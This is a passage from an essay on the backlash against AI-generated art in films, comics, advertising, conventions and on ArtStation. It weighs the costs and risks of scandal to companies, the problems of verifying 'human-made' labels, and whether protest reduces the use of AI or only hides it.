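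The designer's comments, if genuine, suggest that Marvel had a reason to keep AI out that had nothing to do with fans. The designer mentioned contracts that require "wholly original work" and said that nobody legally owns what AI makes. That is a little too sweeping, since an artist may own the parts they added. The designer also said they had been told that some freelancers used AI to fill in backgrounds anyway, but that any picture flagged for this was removed or never reached them. They described Marvel's head of visual development as "very strict" about checking each page.

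The film passed $2 billion in ticket sales in the same week as the complaints. The book's sales might have suffered, but no figures are available.

Days later, fans turned their attention to sketches of King Randor's costume for *Masters of the Universe*. Chromatic Studio, which had made them, confirmed only when asked on Instagram that it used AI to save time in production, but added, "The design work is ours." Creative Bloq's *The Masters of the Universe AI art controversy* quotes a commenter who was sorry to see a good studio use "such a disgusting method" for speed.

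*Masters Of The Universe Director Says The Movie "Deserved A Better Fate"* (2026) reports that the film did badly in cinemas and then well on streaming. It opened in June, two months before the dispute, so the complaints can't explain its poor start. *Supergirl* had also flopped before people began criticising the use of AI on one of its characters (*Supergirl Comes Under Fire For AI Usage With Jason Momoa's Lobo Design*, 2026). The results of these films, one hit and two failures, don't show how audiences react to AI, because people had bought their tickets or stayed at home before they heard about its use.

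Creative Bloq suggests that if studios insist on using AI, they may have to stop showing off how they work. That would be an easy way to reduce *p*, but fans would lose the art books, and concept artists would lose a rare chance to show the public their work.

### Posters and Christmas commercials

Advertising is harder to hide, because it is made to be seen. Coca-Cola made Christmas commercials with AI in 2024, drew a wave of complaints, and did it again in 2025. McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew an AI-made Christmas commercial within days in December 2025. It's difficult to tell how either decision affected sales, because so much else affects what people buy at Christmas. Neither company sells pictures, and people who dislike a commercial can still want the product. Withdrawing the McDonald's commercial was also fairly cheap, because it had only a few weeks left to run.

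Fans pointed to odd-looking hands in Marvel's posters for its *Fantastic Four* film, and a Marvel spokesperson said that "AI was not used in the creation of these posters". According to Coinlive's *Marvel Faces Backlash Over Alleged AI-Generated Fantastic Four Poster*, which takes the statement from the entertainment site TheWrap, some fans didn't believe the denial, while others blamed rushed Photoshop work.

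If Marvel was telling the truth, it lost goodwill over AI without using any. False accusations weaken the reason to hire people. Let *q* be the probability that the public wrongly accuses a human-made picture. Hiring an artist then reduces the risk of a scandal only from *p* to *q*, so the company gains from AI if

*S* > (*p* − *q*) × *L*

In the invented box-cover example, a *q* of 10% lowers the extra risk of using AI from $20,000 to $16,000, and the publisher still hires the artist. If *q* reaches 35%, the extra risk falls to $6,000 and the publisher uses the generator instead. People who call every picture with a strange hand AI-made may therefore be making it easier for companies to stop using artists.

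### Who bans AI, and who keeps it

San Diego Comic-Con used to allow AI pictures in its art show if they were labelled, were not for sale, and credited any artist whose style the prompt had requested. Artists noticed the rule and protested, and within 24 hours the convention banned work made "either partially or wholly" by AI, according to 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*. The old rule had already addressed deception and, to some extent, credit, but the artists wanted more. Karla Ortiz objected to giving space to a technology that works only "because of its training on our works", and said studios were cutting short projects that artists rely on for income. Tiana Oreglia, who wrote to the organisers, added that AI strips away what makes art interesting.

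Comic-Con had little reason to delay the ban, since allowing AI pictures saved it nothing and the convention depends on artists. In the inequality, *S* was close to zero, so even a modest loss was enough to justify a ban. An organiser told Oreglia that the earlier ban on sales had already been meant to discourage AI entries. The Vault artists' collective in Belfast was in a similar position when it banned AI work from its Christmas market in 2025. It objected that AI cannibalises the work of low-paid creatives (The Star, *Belfast artists ban 'cannibalising' AI art at festive market*, 2025), a complaint that combines unpaid training with lost income.

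A photography gallery in the same city, Belfast Exposed, stood by its decision to show AI-generated images by Johnny Sheridan, a recent graduate of Ulster University. May (2026) says in *Everyone in this AI art row has a point* that the exhibition divided creative people. One generated picture published with the article shows a man looking down at a green-haired woman lying in a foam-lined box labelled "Galatea". In the Greek myth, a sculptor falls in love with his statue and it comes to life. An artist might well choose a generator for that subject because the woman is artificial too, much as Anna Ridler chose one for her tulips.

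Critics objected that developers had trained the generator on scraped work. Sheridan's defence was that the pictures took "far more than pressing a button", and Digital Camera World's *It took far more than pressing a button* agreed, though its writer dislikes AI. Sheridan's effort matters to someone who thinks AI pictures show no skill, but a photographer whose pictures were scraped could accept the defence and still object to how the generator was trained.

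The gallery issued a statement on 22 July and turned to a public panel, and its chief executive defended the decision in a BBC article. Sheridan's pictures were probably part of the graduate show *Beneath the Surface*, which Belfast Photo Festival's *Featured Exhibitions* lists at the gallery until 23 July. If so, the show was about to close when the gallery issued its statement, and withdrawing the pictures would have made little difference. A gallery also has less reason than a games company to avoid an argument, since arguments can bring in visitors, though it is not known how many came in this case.

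### ArtStation changes its mind

ArtStation is a website where professional artists, many of them in games and film, post portfolios for recruiters. In December 2022 its members protested by filling the site with anti-AI images. Their reasons differed. Andrew Menjivar, a concept artist at the games company Blizzard, told 80 Level, a trade news site, that the technology "works on theft, plain and simple". The sculptor George Crudo complained that a flood of AI work was taking attention away from people on a site that exists to get them hired. The two complaints need different remedies, because removing every AI picture from ArtStation would not resolve Menjivar's and paying every artist in the training data would not resolve Crudo's.

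ArtStation responded at the time with a "NoAI" tag, which artists could switch on to tell developers not to train on a picture. Its *NoAI Tagging on Projects* explained that the company did not want to become "a gatekeeper" whose terms stifled AI research. In September 2026 it gave up that position. The tag is now on by default for both new and old work, and ArtStation has started working with the internet company Cloudflare to block known AI scrapers while still letting search engines in. "Artists should not have to opt in to ask us to safeguard their work," its announcement said, as quoted in 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work*.

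This is the default refusal that Taylor and colleagues suggested, and it comes nearly four years after the protest. The protest may not be the only cause. Epic Games' *KitBash Acquires ArtStation and Sketchfab* announced ArtStation's sale in August 2026, and a new owner has good reason to win over the site's users. ArtStation also says it has no agreements that let AI companies scrape its pages, so it loses no licence fees by blocking them.

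The remedy is only partial. A tag is only a request, which a scraper can ignore. Blocking does more, but Voelker, Zhao and Savage, computer scientists who studied these tools, point out that few are designed to stop a determined scraper with plenty of money. ArtStation concedes that it can't make public pictures impossible to copy. It also can't recall pictures that developers have already used. Patreon, where fans pay artists a subscription, has made a similar arrangement with Cloudflare. In a press release quoted by 404 Media, Patreon's head of product said that on most of the internet creators have to accept AI training "just to reach and grow an audience".

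Crudo's complaint has had less effect. ArtStation admits that its labels and filters haven't kept AI-generated pictures from swamping the site. *ArtStation is taking action against AI art* (Foley, 2026) describes how these pictures make portfolios harder to find and hinder recruiters. ArtStation promises better tools but doesn't say what they are or when they will arrive. It still allows AI art as long as users have the right to publish it.

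### Selling the human hand

Some companies make a selling point of not using AI. When fans worried about the animated film *Avatar Aang: The Last Airbender*, the animation studio Flying Bark described it as "highly artistic, human-crafted work" and urged them to watch it on Paramount+. The production designer, Jake Panian, said that all the artwork was done by hand, but acknowledged to a fan that a character artist had apparently tried ChatGPT for background research very early on. The Beat, a comics news site, reported both statements.

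Aang's artists drew with ordinary animation software, and hardly anyone would say this made the film less human. Most people would probably forgive the ChatGPT trial too. But anyone who issues a "human-made" label has to decide which tools to allow, such as a generated photograph that a painter used as a reference, or software that fills the gap left by a deleted watermark. Few digital artists can honestly use the label if the rules are too strict, and buyers learn very little from it if they are too loose.

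Someone also has to check whether a work was made with AI. The easiest method is to take the maker's word. ArtStation's *AI Filters* explains that sellers in its marketplace specify for themselves whether they used AI. An honest seller then risks losing customers to a dishonest one. Looking at the finished picture helps somewhat, but readers of Astral Codex Ten who tried it were right only 60% of the time, though the pictures were hard to judge. Cubebrush, an online shop for digital art materials, banned AI content and had its staff hide offending products by hand, but 80 Level's *Cubebrush Marketplace Prohibits AI-Generated Content* reports that some still got through.

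Records of how a picture was made are stronger evidence that a person made it. After a row involving the games company Square Enix, May (2026), in *The Square Enix AI fiasco*, recommended that artists keep their sketches and drafts, since these may be the only proof of human work. A checker could also ask for the layered file or a screen recording. This takes time, and a $30 print brings in too little to pay for much of it. Drafts can also mislead, because someone who traces a generated picture will have a real pencil drawing to show.

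Admitting to using a little AI may be riskier than saying nothing. *Real horror slop* (Fear, 2026) reports that the director Eli Roth confirmed using AI in a "very small portion" of *Ice Cream Man*, and that critics called the film "real horror slop". If the public treats a film with a few seconds of AI the same as a wholly generated one, a director who used only a few seconds has little reason to disclose it.

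### Paying a painter to copy the machine

By December 2026, some people were paying artists to recreate pictures they had generated with AI. TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* describes customers who were already happy with the AI image but wanted a human involved in making it. A company called Art & See helps turn their generated images into physical works. The article compares this with "human washing", a term for brands profiting from the appeal of human craft, sometimes while disguising their own use of AI. The term fits the brands better, because a customer who orders a canvas for the living room isn't deceiving anyone.

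What a customer gets from a painted copy of a generated picture depends on how the picture came about and how much freedom the painter had. Suppose the woman who rejected twenty generated kitchens until she understood that she was angry with her father pays a painter to copy the one she kept. The canvas expresses something of hers, and the painter is like a person with good handwriting who copies out her letter. If another customer takes the first kitchen that appears, a faithful copy adds very little on the expression view, because the painter has spent days on it without deciding what it should convey. The painter would add more by finding the kitchen too cheerful, darkening the window and leaving a chair pushed back from the table.

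The copy fares better under the achievement view. Matching the glow of a screen in wet paint is difficult, and the painter has done it. Similarly, a pianist who performs a piece composed by a computer still deserves credit for playing it. But it would be wrong to praise the painter for the composition as well, and viewers could easily do so if the canvas carries only a signature. "Painted by hand from an AI-generated picture" would be an accurate label. Christie's buyers knew roughly this much about Keke's *Golden Breath*.

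The copy doesn't help the artists whose work is in the training data. A painter earned a fee, which partly addresses the complaint about lost work, but that painter may never have had a picture scraped.

Brands could use the same service to hide AI. If the board-game publisher paid an illustrator $2,000 to redraw a generated cover, and this cut the chance of discovery from 50% to 5%, its expected loss would fall to $2,000. The fee and the expected loss would leave $4,000 of the original $8,000 saving. The publisher had reserved this one job for an artist because it feared protest, but now it could use a generator and a copyist instead and still print "drawn by hand" on the box.

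### Less AI, or AI out of sight

Protest has changed some decisions. The publisher of *Dungeons & Dragons* rewrote its rules for artists, Comic-Con banned AI art from its art show, McDonald's took down a commercial, and ArtStation reversed its default. If the layout designer is right, someone at Marvel was checking a $50 book page by page. These are real gains for artists, and a company that has publicly promised not to use AI will be hurt more if anyone later catches it using AI.

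It's less clear that these changes reduce the use of AI. Oreglia told 404 Media that she had seen more AI art at conventions even as many of them banned it, including in the dealers' hall at one that apparently has no such rule. Dragon Con's organisers called the police to remove a vendor they found selling it. Some artists told Creative Bloq that AI was probably already common in film concept art before this summer's disputes. Similarly, in games, the developer of *Arc Raiders* called the backlash against AI "sensational" after getting caught up in it, but Bloomberg's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026) also calls the game a surprise smash hit.

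Counting public disputes cannot show whether protest makes companies stop using AI or only hide it, because successfully hidden use never becomes public. If 100 studios openly used AI, and after a year of protest 30 had stopped and 50 had only stopped mentioning it, outsiders would see the number fall to 20 when it had really fallen to 70. To find the real number, researchers would need to survey the people who do the work confidentially, or get permission to inspect the working files of randomly chosen studios, before and after a protest. Until someone does this, the best guess is that protest reduces AI use where the picture is itself the product or where the organiser gains little from AI, and reduces it much less in the early stages of production.

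Ortiz's description of studio work suggests how a company can use AI and still show audiences art painted by a person. Artists used to spend long stretches of a project on storyboards and design. Now, she says, a studio may generate the first ideas with AI and tell artists to "just paint this". The artists still have jobs, but for fewer weeks.
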